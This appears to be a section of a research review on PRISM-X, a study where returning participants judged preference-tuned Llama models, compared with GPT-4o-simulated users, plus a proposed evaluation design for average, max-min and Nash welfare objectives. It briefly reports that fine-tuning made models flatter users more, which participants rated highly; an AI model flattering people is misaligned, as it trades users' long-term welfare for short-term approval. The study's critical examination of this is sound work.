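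*PRISM-X* is a rare case in which the people who supplied the preferences also judged the results. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants born in 52 countries returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it
- the same model after direct preference optimization on all participants' PRISM data together
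- a version trained on the same data that also learned a short numerical code for each participant
- an unmodified Llama model whose instructions described the participant, using either demographic facts or a profile written by GPT-4o.

Each participant completed four rounds. Three repeated PRISM's conversation types and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote one prompt, picked the best of the four models' answers, then talked with all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription, up to $10 (their bid). The table shows ratings and bids as differences from the unmodified model.

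| Model | First answer chosen | Rating | Weekly bid | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, personalized | **31.8%** | **+5.8** | **+$0.43** | 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 | $0 | 306 characters |
| Personalized by instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Fine-tuning on PRISM clearly helped, but most of the benefit came from the pooled data. Personalization added only about 1.5 points to the rating, and the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first.

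Length explains some of the preference for fine-tuned models. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage, while the personalized model kept a significant lead over the unmodified one. Fine-tuning also made the models flatter people more and act more like a friend, and participants rated both traits highly. The researchers warn that people may favor these traits in a short test even if the traits do harm over months of use. Human raters avoid the circularity of reward models, but their first impressions are an imperfect measure of welfare.

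### Simulated participants

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, self-description and stated wishes for AI. GPT-4o ranked the models either after reading the participant's four conversations or after holding its own.

Both versions reproduced the broad ranking. Their estimates of the four models' strengths correlated at 0.99 and 0.98 with estimates from human rankings, although high correlations are easy to get with only four models. But the version given the human conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, reversing the participants' order.

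The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals. The first row of the table shows how often a participant's highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first in the same round. Chance is 25% in every column.

| Judge | Same favourite as the participant's ranking | Model shown first ranked best | Model shown last ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings (first column) and rankings | 68.8% | 24.1% | 28.6% |
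| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The simulated users also favoured general debates such as remote work and basic income, and avoided abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and British immigration, which real participants raised. Their conversations were much more alike than those of real participants. The researchers used GPT-4o, now an old model, and gave it simple instructions, so a newer model with more detailed instructions may simulate people better.

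*PRISM-X* trained no models for average, max-min or Nash welfare, but its results bear on how to compare these objectives. Errors about individuals tend to cancel in an average over everyone, so a simulation may be good enough to show that one policy is much better than another on average. Max-min requires knowing how a particular group fares. Fewer errors cancel within a single group, and a shared bias doesn't cancel at all. Simulated users who resemble one another and avoid contested topics would probably understate disagreement between groups, which would make the objectives look more alike than they are. If two objectives differ by as little as the two fine-tuned models did, a simulation could easily rank them in the wrong order.

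The small benefit of personalization is some evidence that participants share many preferences, which fits Eldagla and colleagues' failure to find stable personal tastes. The researchers had expected that training on people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, but they found no such effect. They caution that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the topics they raise. An average over participants also can't show whether pooling harmed a small group. Only eight Muslim and two Hindu participants returned, far too few to tell.

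### Whether one person's 70 equals another's

Even with human raters, finding the worst-off group requires comparing different people's ratings. In PRISM, eight participants rated the same reply, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their average scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. A greeting can hardly be that much more useful to one person than to another, so much of the range probably comes from how people use the rating slider.

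Kirk and colleagues describe two explanations for a participant who gives low scores throughout. The person may use the lower part of the scale, in which case a researcher should correct for it, or may come from a community whose questions the models answer badly, in which case the low scores are the information a max-min objective depends on. Researchers cannot tell from PRISM's data which explanation is correct.

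The choice of correction can change which policy wins. Suppose Ana rates policy P at 90 and policy Q at 70, while Ben rates P at 30 and Q at 40.

| Treatment of the ratings | Ana: P, Q | Ben: P, Q | Higher average | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 90, 70 | 30, 40 | P | Q |
| Each person's mean subtracted | +10, −10 | −5, +5 | P | P |
| Also divided by each person's spread | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | Tie | Tie |

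Subtracting the means removes the evidence that Ben is worse off, so max-min switches from Q to P. Dividing by the spread also removes the evidence that Ana cares more about the choice than Ben does, and then neither objective can distinguish P from Q. The first row is right if Ben is badly served, and the second is better if he is only a strict rater.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of how to rank translation systems, explains why researchers standardize ratings anyway. In that setting, harsh raters give scores of greater magnitude and can dominate the ranking. This is a good reason to standardize when the goal is to find the best system and all raters are equally trustworthy, but the goal here is also to find out who is badly served. In Kirk and colleagues' check, standardizing hardly changed the order of PRISM's 21 models, but raw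 and standardized ratings could still identify different worst-off groups.

Kirk and colleagues also warn that the ratings may not reflect what people want from an assistant. Some participants may have given a bad model a high score because it was offensive or controversial, which made it more fun to talk to. The researchers cite economists' view that it is foolish to rely heavily on such scores when comparing people.

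*PRISM-X* tried the suggested alternative of asking people what they would pay, but this does not solve the problem. After the researchers accounted for the model and the type of conversation, participants' typical bids still had a standard deviation of about $1.93, over four times the $0.43 gap between the best-liked model and the unmodified one. A max-min rule applied to these bids would mostly protect people who bid little for any model, whether because they were dissatisfied, had low incomes or rarely used AI.

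### An evaluation with fresh raters from each group

A better test would begin by training four policies from the same starting model on the same labels, one each with pooled training, average welfare, max-min and Nash welfare. The starting model would be a fifth option. Each training method should be run several times, because differences between runs could otherwise be mistaken for differences between objectives.

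New people should judge the results, because an aggregation method should serve members of a group who supplied no labels. *PRISM-X* had to bring back its original participants because it tested personalization. The researchers should name the groups in advance, recruit similar numbers from each, and weight the groups by population in the average. Detecting a 55% preference for one policy over another with the usual 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons. At four per person, that is nearly 200 people in each group, and more if one person's answers tend to agree. *PRISM-X* paid £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, so ten groups of 200 would cost about £21,000 in wages. Groups that are hard to recruit or need translated materials would cost more.

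Every participant should judge all five options in random order, without knowing which is which. Some prompts, including contested ones, should be the same for everyone, and the rest should be participants' own. The researchers should limit response length or report the results with and without an adjustment for it, and ask some participants to judge the options again after a few weeks of use.

Because each person sees every option, the researchers can report what share of each group prefers each policy to the starting model, without assuming that a rating of 70 means the same thing to everyone. These shares don't show how strongly people feel, so participants should also rate the answers, along with a few fixed responses such as a plainly wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal. If two groups rate the fixed responses alike but one rates all the policies lower, the policies are more likely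 to be serving that group badly than the group is to be rating strictly. Nash welfare would still need an agreed zero point, and the researchers should show how its result changes under several choices of that point.

The researchers should report the average result and the worst-off group's result separately for each policy, with margins of error. A group may score lowest by chance, so they could use half of the raters to identify the worst-off group and the other half to measure its welfare. They could then score the same answers with reward models and simulated users. If those scores gave the same worst-off group and the same order of policies as the human ratings, later studies could rely on reward models and simulated users with more confidence.
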